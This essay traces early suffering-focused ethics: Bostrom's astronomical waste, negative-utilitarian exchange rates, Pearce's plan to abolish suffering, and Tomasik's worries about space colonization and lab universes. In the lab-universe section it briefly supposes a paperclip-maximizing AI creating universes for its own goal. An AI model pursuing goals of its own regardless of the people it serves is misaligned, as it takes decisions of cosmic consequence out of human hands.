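# Early essays on astronomical future suffering, before the term "s-risk" (2005–2015)

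## The argument for filling space with life, and the people who doubted it

Between about 2005 and 2015, a small circle of utilitarians and animal advocates argued, mostly on personal websites and one internet forum, that humanity's spread into space could multiply suffering instead of happiness. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on the total wellbeing of everyone affected. Many utilitarians who thought about the far future had concluded that nothing mattered more than getting humanity safely off the Earth. The circle, whose best-known writer was Brian Tomasik, accepted most of that reasoning, including the enormous number of future lives, but doubted that those lives would be good. Their worry is now called "s-risk", short for "suffering risk", meaning a risk of suffering vastly greater than all that has existed on Earth so far. The term dates only from September 2016, when David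 Althaus and Lukas Gloor used it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

### Astronomical waste

The standard statement of the case for filling space with people is *Astronomical Waste*, a seven-page article in the journal *Utilitas* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom started from the fact that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living worthwhile lives, so each century of delay before colonization means fewer such lives. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

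For the larger of his two main estimates, Bostrom assumed that people can exist as computer programs. If each of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars were surrounded by computing machinery of a kind engineers had already sketched, performing 10⁴² operations per second, the total would be 10⁵⁵ operations per second. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, and thought that simulating its surroundings would add little. The machinery could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century (Bostrom does not spell this step out), a century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

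For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, Bostrom gives a smaller figure, which assumes that an average star could support ten billion biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ of them at once, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. Bostrom gives no loss per century for this case, but the same arithmetic makes it about 10²³. He also mentions a much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković based on the rate at which entropy increases, but sets it aside because no known technology comes close to using all that energy. The exact numbers hardly matter to him, because even if they were wrong by many orders of magnitude, the loss would still far outweigh anything else a philanthropist might address.

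All this looks like a case for haste, since reaching the stars one second sooner would be worth 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom drew a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today could speed up or slow down colonization by years or decades at most. A delay of ten million years uses up one percent of a billion-year future. Lowering the chance of losing that whole future by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. So utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed and work to reduce existential risk, meaning any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. That conclusion has since taken over the phrase. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry points out, later authors who write of "astronomical waste" usually mean that colonization fails, and seldom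 that it comes late. (The EA Forum is the main online forum of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

The argument works only if merely possible people count morally. Bostrom also considered "person-affecting" utilitarians, who believe our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. In their view, if humanity suddenly went extinct, each of six billion living people would lose about 40 years of life, a disaster in the same range as world poverty or disease. Speed matters to them again if some people now alive might survive to enjoy the colonized galaxy.

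The doubters questioned a premise that Bostrom covered in three sentences, that the future lives would be worth having. If *N* is the number of future lives and *v* is their average value, the total value at stake is *N* × *v*. The astronomical figures all concern *N*. They are a reason to put humanity's survival first if *v* is positive, but if *v* is negative, the same 10³⁸ lives per century would be a catastrophe, and raising the odds of survival would make it more likely. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) reversed the argument by questioning whether *v* is positive.

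Bostrom called the premise weak, meaning that it assumes little. People commonly think that even present human lives are worth living, and a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a decent life. These grounds are reasonable for human lives, but they don't cover wild animals that colonists might take with them, or programs that can suffer without resembling people. And a civilization able to provide decent lives might not do so. Much of what Tomasik and the others wrote over the next decade addressed these two gaps.

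### How much happiness outweighs how much suffering

Whether *v* is positive depends partly on facts about the future and partly on how one weighs happiness against suffering. Classical utilitarians count the two equally and hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters, or that it always comes before creating happiness. Negative-leaning utilitarians take a position between these, holding that happiness counts but that a great deal of it is needed to outweigh intense suffering.

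Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* traces negative utilitarianism to a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all one man's pleasure another man's pain. R. N. Smart then named the view and raised the lasting objection that a consistent negative utilitarian ought to welcome the destruction of the world, because it would involve far less suffering than life going on as usual. Popper replied that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy. Ord says this more or less ended the discussion among academic philosophers, but it resumed online.

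Tomasik (2013) explained the main varieties with three intuitions that cannot all be true:

- Enough happiness can make up for a small pain, such as mild nausea.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
- No number of days in heaven could make up for one day in hell, which Tomasik pictures as drowning in lava with the nerves intact.

If the day in hell is only finitely many times worse than nausea, and happiness can outweigh nausea, then enough happiness can outweigh the day in hell. This contradicts the claim that no amount of happiness can, so one of these claims must be rejected. Denying that happiness can outweigh nausea leads to plain negative utilitarianism, while accepting that it can outweigh the day in hell leads to the negative-leaning view. Allowing some pains to be infinitely worse than others leads to what Tomasik calls threshold negative utilitarianism, where happiness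 can compensate for suffering only up to some intensity. Tomasik could not decide which claim to reject. Ord thinks the threshold view is especially odd, because pains can be lined up from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next, and somewhere in the line a tiny step would have to make an infinite difference.

Negative-leaning utilitarians differ from classical ones in their exchange rate, which is how much happiness they think is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Imagine a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. At a rate of one to one, it is worth 100 − 10 = +90, and people should work hard to bring it about. At a rate of 100 to one, it is worth 100 − (100 × 10) = −900, and they should hope it never happens. Two people with these rates could agree about every event in that future and still disagree about whether it is good. Its value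 changes from positive to negative at a rate of 10 to one, which is its ratio of happiness to suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk generalizes this into the rule that, by a person's own values, reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than that person's exchange rate.

The rates in the debate were much further apart. In the August 2016 text of his essay, Tomasik guesses that humanity's future holds between one and ten times as much expected pleasure as pain, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. If he were a negative-leaning utilitarian, his own exchange rate would be above a million, the kind of figure that Carl Shulman and others disputed. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions well-known effective altruists who privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one, which it considers far too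 high. Even that ratio would fall short of Tomasik's rate. With a rate like his, almost no plausible discovery about the future could change the conclusion, so better forecasting alone would not settle the argument.

*Utilitarian Exchange Rates*, on Tomasik's website Essays on Reducing Suffering, describes one way to choose such a number. One can use the rate one already lives by, on the ground that there is no special reason to treat one's own future moments differently from other people's. One difficulty, also noted in the essay, is that hardly any of the people asked how much healthy life they would trade for a minute of burning alive have experienced anything like it.

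Ord raises a deeper problem by asking what could make a unit of happiness the same size as a unit of suffering. If the units measure moral importance, the two are equal by definition and everyone is a classical utilitarian. If they measure how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing, the negative-leaning view implies condemning trades that are good for everyone involved. For example, anyone who thinks it takes more than two units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering must forbid a trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, even if everybody wants to accept it.

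Knutsson (2016), a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused views, replied that classical utilitarians have the same problem, because "equal weight" also presupposes a common scale. If people's values already affect how large they judge a pain to be, both sides can claim to weigh happiness and suffering equally, and the negative-leaning side just judges the same pain to be worse. That seems a fair answer to the charge of incoherence. It is a less satisfying answer to Ord's bargain, because it implies that the people who want the trade have misjudged it. Tomasik avoids the measuring problem by stipulating that his units are those the median classical utilitarian would use, which at least gives his figure of a million a meaning.

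### The people and the dates

The oldest text in this tradition is *The Hedonistic Imperative*, in which the British philosopher David Pearce proposed in 1995 to abolish suffering with biotechnology. Tomasik wrote to Pearce in June 2006, aged 19, and Pearce's first thought was how to get him a website, according to *History of This Website* on Essays on Reducing Suffering. Until that year Tomasik had been, by his own description, a very ordinary utilitarian who considered creating new happy beings a priority. Pearce's writings, and a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering, changed his mind. He first published as "Alan Dawrst", and from 2009 to 2013 he worked as a software engineer on Microsoft's search engine, according to his biographical page, *Brian Tomasik*.

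Much of the arguing took place on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum named after Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus". According to the EA Forum, its contributors included Ord, Tomasik and Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future who became Tomasik's most persistent critic. When a member opened the thread *should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?* (2012), Tomasik remarked that this seemed to be "the eternal question on this forum" and linked to three earlier threads. Swiss and German effective altruists were also involved. Their projects included Sentience Politics, a think tank opposed to discrimination based on species, and the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving. In 2013, Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

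Most of the dates below come from Timelines, a wiki of chronologies, in particular its *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, *Timeline of Felicifia* and *Timeline of effective altruism*. The date of Shulman's post comes from a reading list on the EA Forum.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Pearce writes *The Hedonistic Imperative* |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste" |
| June 2006 | Tomasik's essays go online |
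| Late 2006 | Seth Baum turns his personal blog, Felicifia, into a forum |
| 2008 | Tomasik renames his site "Essays on Reducing Suffering"; Felicifia moves to new software |
| 2009 | Tomasik publishes "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" |
| December 2011 | Tomasik writes the first version of "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering" |
| March 2012 | Shulman publishes "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?" |
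| 2013 | The Foundational Research Institute (July) and Sentience Politics begin work |
| June 2014 | Raising for Effective Giving launches |
| October 2014 | Felicifia stops accepting new members |
| September 2016 | Althaus and Gloor introduce the term "s-risk" |

### Essays that kept changing

Bostrom's article appeared in print in 2003, and its text has not changed since. Most of the other texts are web pages that their authors kept revising for years. Tomasik warns that the "last nontrivial update" date at the top of his pages means only that he changed something that day, perhaps a single paragraph, not that he reread the rest. If scholars must give one year, he slightly prefers the year of first publication, because most of the text usually dates from then. In his own citations of such pages, he gives the title and omits the year.

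Tomasik kept revising *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* for years after he wrote it. Its heading gives December 2011 as the date of writing and lists major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and a last one in July 2019. Althaus and Gloor cite it as a work of 2013. The present text compares simulated wars with the battles in *Total War: Rome II*, a video game released in September 2013, so at least that passage cannot be from the original. The text also gives a probability of about 70 percent that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces. Tomasik had written about 75 percent in March 2013, so the 70 percent is a later estimate, not his opinion in 2011.

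The essay on the three intuitions has also changed. The 2016 text states the ratio of future pleasure to pain without qualification. The later version, *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* on Essays on Reducing Suffering, gives the ratio "as judged by a typical traditional (non-suffering-focused) utilitarian". It also has a new section on whether arguments like Ord's, which use a long series of slightly different pains, rest on a fallacy about vague boundaries. In both versions, Tomasik thanks a reader for finding a major flaw in the original, which he had posted on Felicifia.

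Even the paper that introduced "s-risk" has been revised. The Center on Long-Term Risk last edited it in August 2019, and its summary now reads "cosmically significant amounts of suffering", where an abstract catalogued under Althaus (2019) has "astronomical quantities". Posts on Felicifia are often a better guide to what people thought at the time because they are dated. Tomasik revised some of those too, but he usually dated his additions. A sentence from one of these pages is good evidence of what its author thought on the date of the copy that contains it, but an earlier copy is needed to show what the author thought in an earlier year.

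## David Pearce's The Hedonistic Imperative (1995) and the plan to abolish suffering

David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) is another web text written in stages. Pearce wrote the manifesto in 1995 and added replies to objections over the following years. His proposal to relieve suffering on other planets comes from one of these later replies. He has credited Lewis Mancini with an earlier plan for a world without pain, which appeared in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 1990 and which hardly anyone noticed.

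### Gradients instead of pain

Pearce started from the idea that pain, anxiety and discontent evolved because they helped genes spread, whatever they did to the animals that felt them. Feedback in the brain also pulls mood back toward a partly inherited level after almost any event. Because of this "hedonic treadmill", lottery winners and newlyweds soon feel much as they did before. Pearce concluded that no political or economic reform could end suffering, because its cause lies in how brains are built. He predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove that cause in every species that can feel over the next thousand years or so, and that the world's last unpleasant experience would be an event with a precise date.

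Pain is useful, though, because an animal that felt nothing when it touched fire would not live long. Pearce wanted to keep the warning signal but remove the unpleasantness by having people and animals move along "gradients" of well-being, where some states are wonderful and others merely good. He gave rough numbers in *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast he recorded with Tomasik. If experience today runs from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, people in his future might live between +70 and +100. A burn might then take someone from +95 to +72. They would still pull their hand off the stove, because +72 is much worse than +95, but they would not suffer.

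Pearce's best evidence that such a mind could work is a small group of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are extremely happy almost all the time, yet they respond sensibly to events and tend to be energetic and productive. He discussed them in talks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a conference on happiness, the text of which is on his website, HedWeb, as *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). But hyperthymic people still feel pain when they burn themselves, so they show that a mind can work with a much higher baseline of happiness, not that it could work without any unpleasant experience.

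In the same talk, Pearce compared three ways of abolishing suffering. The crudest is wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centers through implanted electrodes. Its effect never seems to wear off, but people in uniform bliss would stop responding to the world and wouldn't bother to raise children, so selection would work against them. The second is better drugs. The Hedonistic Imperative describes a precedent from the early 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid. Many became exceptionally happy within weeks, although most had not been depressed. But relying on drugs would mean medicating every child from birth, so Pearce treated them mainly as a stopgap until the third option, genetic engineering, could raise people's baseline happiness.

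Pearce did not think abolishing suffering required converting the public to his ethics. He expected that parents would soon choose their children's genes, and that few would choose a gloomy child. He admitted that this was not a rigorous argument, and that if people stopped aging, society might have to take reproductive choices away from individuals. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor to the manifesto, describes the genetic basis of suffering as vastly more complex than it seemed in 1995. Thousands of genes each contribute a little to well-being. Twin and adoption studies attribute 40 to 50 percent of its variation to heredity, but scores built from common genetic variants account for only 5 to 10 percent.

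R. N. Smart had said that negative utilitarians ought to welcome the end of the world. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, and his plan gives them a different goal. Other people would also have to give up little for it. Pearce said in the podcast that a hundred fans of a hundred football teams can't all see their team win, but technology could make all of them happier without changing which team they support. People have already accepted a similar change, pain relief in surgery. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* cites a contributor to a New York medical journal who held in 1847 that pain was vital to surgery, and Pearce expects the case for keeping emotional pain to seem just as mistaken one day.

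### Predators, eggs and the transhumanists

Pearce meant "all sentient life" literally. Even if everyone became vegan, he argued, animals in the wild would still starve, die of thirst and eat one another alive. In the 2009 BLTC essay *Reprogramming Predators*, he noted that people put down a dog that kills a toddler but watch a lion kill a zebra on television as evening entertainment. He saw no good reason for this difference if a zebra can suffer as much as a toddler.

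The essay gives two options for predators. People could let them die out with long-acting contraceptives, using the same drugs more selectively to keep zebra and buffalo from overrunning the parks, or they could alter the predators' genes to stop them hunting. The first option is made more plausible by the work of wardens in South Africa's Kruger National Park, who have used contraception on elephants as an alternative to shooting them. For smaller creatures and the oceans, Pearce relied on computers and tiny robots that did not yet exist.

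Some of the opposition came from people who care about animals. Vegan Place's *A Cruelty-Free World?* objects that animal rights are about more than pain relief, and that turning lions into vegetarians would be "human dominion on overdrive". Pearce usually answers that humans already interfere with nature on an enormous scale and can only choose whether to do it kindly. This is a better reply to people who think nature should be left alone than to people who object to the control itself.

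Pearce also had to explain why anyone would pay for all this. In the 2007 talk he appealed to what he called the Principle of Weak Benevolence. Most shoppers will choose free-range eggs if battery eggs are only a penny cheaper, but when the difference is 20 pence, sales of free-range eggs fall sharply. On this view, people are already slightly kind, and humanity could rescue wild animals without becoming morally better, as long as technology made doing so almost free.

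An organized movement supported at least part of Pearce's plan. In 1998 he and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, according to the EA Forum. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as aging. Those who, like Pearce, consider suffering the most important of these limits call themselves abolitionists. In its founding declaration, the movement advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds. Bostrom published his argument about astronomical waste in 2003, so two of the main optimistic pictures of the far future came from the founders of this small association.

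### The letter of June 2006

Tomasik's essays began as a school assignment in 2003, when his high-school English teacher made the class write 500 words a week, usually on a philosophical question. He kept writing after the school year ended. In the summer of 2005 he sent a collection of these pieces to a few friends, and by June 2006 it had become one long document. He wrote to Pearce that month. On Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says that Pearce soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him and that he learned HTML to put the essays there.

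The utilitarianism he gave up that year was in the style of Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty. He came to feel that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of something like torture. In the 2018 podcast, he mentioned some theoretical arguments, for example that creating a miserable being seems wrong while failing to create a happy one does not, but said that emotion mattered most. He had sometimes suffered intensely himself, and extreme pain had a moral urgency for him that nothing else did. Pearce arrived at nearly the same priority with the opposite theory of what morality is, since he believes that the badness of agony is an objective fact about the world.

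Tomasik's site was called "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" until 2008, when he renamed it "Essays on Reducing Suffering" at a friend's suggestion. He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and many people disliked the word, whereas almost everyone favors reducing suffering. He kept the old address, utilitarian-essays.com, until autumn 2014, when he moved the site to reducing-suffering.org. One drawback of the old address was that when he tried to advertise, Google mistook the site for a business selling students essays to plagiarize. The site started many arguments, but its audience was small, with about 145 unique page views a day by 2013.

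### Cosmic rescue missions

If suffering is bad wherever it happens, ending it on Earth may not be enough. A correspondent named Tom Murcko raised this with Pearce, who replied in HedWeb's *Objections*. Murcko argued that Pearce's ethics seemed to require humanity to spread through the universe as fast as practical, eliminating suffering everywhere. He added that if there were millions of other intelligent species, some would be far more advanced than humans, and the universe would end up however the most advanced of them wanted. Human efforts would then make only a local and temporary difference.

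Pearce accepted the duty but questioned whether the millions of species exist. Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilizations and found none. From this he tentatively concluded that no spacefaring civilization exists within a few billion light years and that any rescue is "up to us". Engineers had already studied "von Neumann probes", robots that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. Pearce proposed sending such probes on a "cosmic rescue mission" to redesign ecosystems full of pain. Covering our galaxy, with its 400 billion stars, would take millions or perhaps tens of millions of years. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, our descendants might never get beyond the local supercluster of galaxies.

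Pearce thought it quite possible that animals comparable to antelopes exist on other planets. The absence of radio signals is no evidence against them, since such animals don't build transmitters. He argued that they would suffer because early life probably has to use carbon chemistry and liquid water, and once it evolves bodies that move around, pleasure and pain are an efficient way of steering them. Pleasure and pain may therefore well have evolved elsewhere too. If so, much the same genetic repairs would work there, though he conceded that this was "a lot of ifs".

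The idea of rescuing aliens from suffering gives people who care mainly about suffering a reason to want humanity in space, because nobody would be left to carry out a rescue if humans died out. Tomasik called it a nice idea in his essay on astronomical future suffering, but listed several reasons to doubt it. Nobody has found any aliens. If they exist, most probably resemble bacteria or plants, and even intelligent ones might be more like robots without emotions. Environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and most other people would see no point in paying for a rescue unless they also planned to mine the planet.

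None of these points is decisive alone. Pearce had granted the first himself, and Tomasik thought it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to be conscious, which weakens the second. Even a small chance of relieving suffering on billions of planets might matter a lot. But the same ships could do harm, and Tomasik's comparison is more persuasive on this point. More planets could probably support life than already have it. Humans might bring animals to them by terraforming (altering a planet so that Earth life can live there) or by directed panspermia (deliberately sending out microbes or other seeds of life), and Earth's animals are known to suffer. A small capsule that starts life is also much easier to send than a probe that must find alien animals and rewrite their genes, and easier even than a "berserker" probe, which would just kill everything.

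Tomasik also doubted part of this. Terraforming would take thousands of years, and he expected digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, within a few hundred. Those minds were also the basis for a further objection, which holds whether or not aliens exist. Even if every reachable planet were full of suffering animals and Earth's descendants were committed to helping them all, he expected colonization to increase total suffering. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy (Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light), while an advanced civilization could capture far more and run vastly more minds. If the rescuers ran a million times as many minds as there were animals in the ecosystem they saved, the mission would do more harm than good unless the average mind suffered less than a millionth as much as the average animal had.

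This works only if computers can suffer, and Pearce thinks they can't. His plan for space has changed too. In his 2025 talk *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, he called human spacefaring unrealistic and left the rescues to artificial intelligence, which he considers a "digital zombie" that feels nothing. That avoids Tomasik's million suffering rescuers, but it raises a problem that Pearce listed among his own open questions, which is how a machine that has never felt anything would recognize which creatures can suffer.

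### Will technology end suffering or multiply it?

The fullest statement of the disagreement is by Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*. He described Pearce as a friend and visionary and thought the book had done enormous good by spreading concern about suffering. He just didn't expect the technology to do what Pearce hoped. Tomasik thought it more than 50 percent likely that most biological life on Earth would be gone within a few centuries, replaced by machines. If biology did survive, he thought work on animal genes would still be premature. Either civilization would have collapsed and could not afford the project, or it would have advanced and could do the work far more cheaply than people could in the near future. (This gives little weight to the animals alive in the meantime.)

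Pearce rejected wireheading partly because wireheads would lose out to people who stayed unplugged. Tomasik asked whether people living on gradients of bliss might lose out in the same way. Evolution produced creatures that feel both happiness and suffering, which suggests that suffering may give some competitive edge. If it does, those who keep it could outcompete those who give it up, unless a single world power stopped such competition. Pearce's point about parents choosing happy children partly answers this, since evolution would no longer be blind. But parents don't control competition between rival states, companies or machines, which was the kind that worried Tomasik.

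Pearce and Tomasik both had a low opinion of human generosity but drew opposite conclusions from it. Pearce noticed that people will pay a penny more for kinder eggs, and he expected technology to make kindness in general that cheap. Tomasik noticed that governments had not even outlawed factory farming. People were still debating whether to use gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, to eliminate or alter mosquitoes and save over a million human lives a year. He found it almost unimaginable that they would take larger risks for the sake of insects. He preferred to encourage things people already do for selfish reasons, such as economic development that shrinks wildlife habitat. He tentatively guessed that humans had already unintentionally reduced the suffering on Earth by about 10 percent in this way.

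Tomasik thought Pearce's research program might even make things worse, because advances in neuroscience could speed up the development of powerful artificial intelligence and teach people how to build digital beings that suffer. Pearce replies that there will be no such beings. A conscious mind joins sights, sounds and feelings into one experience, and he argued in the podcast that ordinary digital computers can't do this. Even if every American exchanged signals at enormous speed, he said, the population of the United States would not become a single mind. Tomasik thought that a computer could process information in a way similar enough to a brain. In his 2016 essay, he also argued to people who side with Pearce that if digital minds would outnumber biological ones a million to one, even someone who gives them only a 1 percent chance of being conscious should expect them to account for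 most of the minds that matter. To reject this conclusion, Pearce has to be almost certain of his theory, and he did say that if conscious beings could arise in such computers, his understanding of mind and reality would be wrong.

Pearce has remained hopeful about the long run, and in an undated post on HedWeb he calls the far future "inconceivably sublime". Near the end of the podcast, however, he was much less confident. He had urged people to sort out the problems on Earth and wait at least a few centuries before colonizing other stars. Tomasik replied that expansion would be hard to stop, just as nuclear weapons were developed even though almost everybody wishes they hadn't been. Pearce said he feared that Tomasik might be right. He used to think about cosmic rescue missions, but now suspected that there was nobody nearby to rescue, and that if there was, humans or their successors would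 more likely go out and create more suffering. In his more optimistic moments he still thought that people would phase out suffering altogether within a few centuries, though he said that these were really guesses.

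## "Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering": an argument from cosmology

Pearce's rescue missions could reach no further than the local supercluster of galaxies. Tomasik also worried about suffering without such a limit, because humans or their descendants might create new universes in a laboratory. In *Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he gives this a small but non-negligible probability and argues that it would cause infinite suffering, a more extreme claim than any other early essay makes.

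Tomasik probably posted the essay between June 2006, when he began building his website, and October 2008. In Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering*, an interview with "Alan Dawrst" dated 29 October 2008, the interviewer remarks that Dawrst has given laboratory universes considerable thought. The essay has changed since. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, by multifoliaterose, a member of the online forum Less Wrong, quotes an older abstract under the title "Creating Infinite Suffering: Lab Universes". In that abstract, Dawrst predicted that many inhabitants of the new universes would be small, short-lived organisms with far more pain than happiness, and concluded that creating infinitely many universes would be "infinitely bad". The present summary omits these organisms, mentions infinitely many additional Holocausts, and calls lab universes very bad "according to several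 ethical views". Tomasik cannot have added the page's quotations from Zeeya Merali's book *A Big Bang in a Little Room* before 2017.

### How to start a universe

Most cosmologists believe that the universe began with inflation, a split second of extremely rapid expansion. According to the theory, space was then in a "false vacuum", a high-energy state. The biography *Stephen Hawking* (2002) compares it to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until it suddenly turns to ice. Ordinary matter thins out as space expands, but a false vacuum keeps the same energy density, so doubling its volume doubles the energy inside. Energy is still conserved because the negative energy of gravity offsets the gain.

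A new universe might therefore need very little material. Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflation theory, wrote that a milligram of matter in the right state could be enough, and that it would produce infinitely many universes, because in most models inflation always continues somewhere. Guth (2022), in *The Measure Problem in Eternally Inflating Universes*, explains that pieces of the inflating region keep breaking off to form "pocket universes", each with its own big bang, while the region itself grows forever. We would live in one of these pockets. The new universe would not endanger the laboratory, because it would expand into its own space and separate from ours. From outside it would look like a microscopic black hole that gives off a little radiation and vanishes.

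Getting inflation started is much harder. The pressure inside a small bubble of false vacuum is negative, so the surrounding space tends to crush it. To avoid this, the bubble would have to be expanding extremely fast from the start. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, under plausible assumptions, this requires an initial singularity, a point where density becomes infinite and the known laws of physics break down. Nobody knows how to make one. Farhi and Guth suggested that the bubble might instead reach this expansion by quantum tunneling, in which a system occasionally crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. But according to a popular account that Tomasik quotes, quantum effects would also make the bubble vanish before it could expand.

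Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed a different seed in 2006, the magnetic monopole, a hypothetical heavy particle with only one magnetic pole. Crashing other particles into a monopole would add mass to it until it began to inflate, and the resulting bubble would be stable. Nobody has found a monopole. Colliding an electron with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, could in principle make one, but only with far more energy than existing accelerators can supply. The physicists Tomasik quotes were divided on the overall prospects. Alexander Vilenkin called the creation of a universe possible in principle, while Guth said the question was "all up in the air" and seemed a little less likely than it had ten years earlier.

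Even a civilization able to create a universe would get no practical benefit from it. Linde pointed out that the makers could not enter the new universe, draw energy from it or watch it develop. Their only way to leave a message might be to encode it in the universe's physical constants. Tomasik thought curiosity might be reason enough to create one, and quoted the physicist Brian Greene, who said he might have "a little trouble resisting".

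Tomasik also thought the decision might belong to artificial minds with very different motives. A paperclip maximizer (the stock example of a powerful AI pursuing a goal that humans find pointless) might create universes because some of them would contain paperclips. An AI that cared only about American military dominance of the galaxy might have no interest in other universes. He called all this speculation.

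### From infinite universes to infinite suffering

Suppose that each new universe has a probability *p* of containing suffering. Among *n* universes, the expected number with suffering is *n* × *p*, which grows without limit as *n* does, however small *p* is. If there are infinitely many universes and they develop independently, then infinitely many of them will contain suffering with probability one, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. Because our own universe contains suffering, *p* is above zero, at least if the new universes can have similar laws.

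An infinite collection does not have to include everything. As Vilenkin noted, the series 1, 3, 5, 7... never reaches an even number. But in inflation, random quantum events set the starting conditions of each universe, so every physically possible history has some chance of occurring. Some physicists think that only finitely many different histories can fit into the 13.7 billion years since the big bang. In that case, each would occur infinitely often, including histories in which Hitler won the Second World War. Tomasik's conclusion requires only that *p* be above zero, so it does not depend on this.

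The same reasoning guarantees infinite happiness. Tomasik conceded this in the 2008 interview but thought suffering would dominate. Simple animals probably evolve on many more planets than intelligent ones do, and most small animals have far more offspring than can survive. He said he would rather not exist than live for a few weeks as a fly and die of venom in a spider's web. People who believe no happiness can outweigh torture don't need to show that suffering dominates, but anyone else has to subtract one infinite quantity from another, and ∞ − ∞ has no definite value.

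### The moral principles and the survey

Tomasik did not rely on his own weighting of suffering alone. He listed several principles that might persuade other people:

- "Never again": creating lab universes would mean carrying out the Holocaust infinitely many times.
- The problem of evil: people ask how a good god could have made a world with so much suffering, and the creators of lab universes would be doing the same thing.
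- Ends don't justify means: the happiness and beauty in the new universes would not excuse the torture that came with them.
- Asymmetric population ethics: creating a life of suffering is more wrong than failing to create a happy one.

He added prioritarianism (which gives extra weight to the worst off), versions of utilitarianism that do not focus on creating happiness, and the view that "playing god" is wrong.

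The problem of evil seems to me the most interesting of these, because religious philosophers have an answer that physicists could not use. Li and Saad's *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics* discusses and challenges the proposal that God created all the universes worth creating and no others, including ours despite its evils. Someone who set off eternal inflation could not choose which universes to create. Linde thought a creator might be able to set the physical laws of a new universe, but many histories are possible under any set of laws, and the creator would get all of them.

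Eduardo Guendelman, who works on the physics of baby universes, told Merali that the moral question did not trouble him. He compared creating a universe to having children, who will also experience both pain and joy. But unlike parents, the creators of a universe could never help anyone in it. Sakai thought society should worry about the issue eventually, but that it could wait because any experiment was decades away. In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, an extract from Merali's book published in Popular Science, other physicists avoid the question by calling it beyond their purview.

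Tomasik also asked about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, whether they would favor creating lab universes. Thirty-seven said yes and 62 said no. The 63 percent against would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample were random, and Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the public. Tomasik doesn't report how he worded the question, and the answers may have depended heavily on whether it mentioned torture. He wanted further surveys. Majority opposition would offer limited protection anyway, since a single willing laboratory could create such a universe.

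### Does one more infinity matter?

Carl Shulman doubted that creating lab universes would make any difference. If natural inflation already produces infinitely many universes, he argued, there is infinite suffering and infinite happiness whatever anyone does. People can change only the "measure", the relative share of each kind of thing in the whole. Physicists have not agreed on how to calculate it. On some accounts, creating baby universes would leave the measure unchanged, and on others, different actions could more than offset the effect.

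Vilenkin illustrates the difficulty with whole numbers in FQXi's *Measuring Up the Multiverse*. If you pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, there seem to be as many odd numbers as even ones. But you can also group 1 with 2 and 4, then 3 with 6 and 8, and never run out of either kind, so there seem to be twice as many even numbers. Tomasik's claim that suffering would dominate happiness in the new universes has the same problem, because with infinite amounts of both, the ratio depends on the order of counting.

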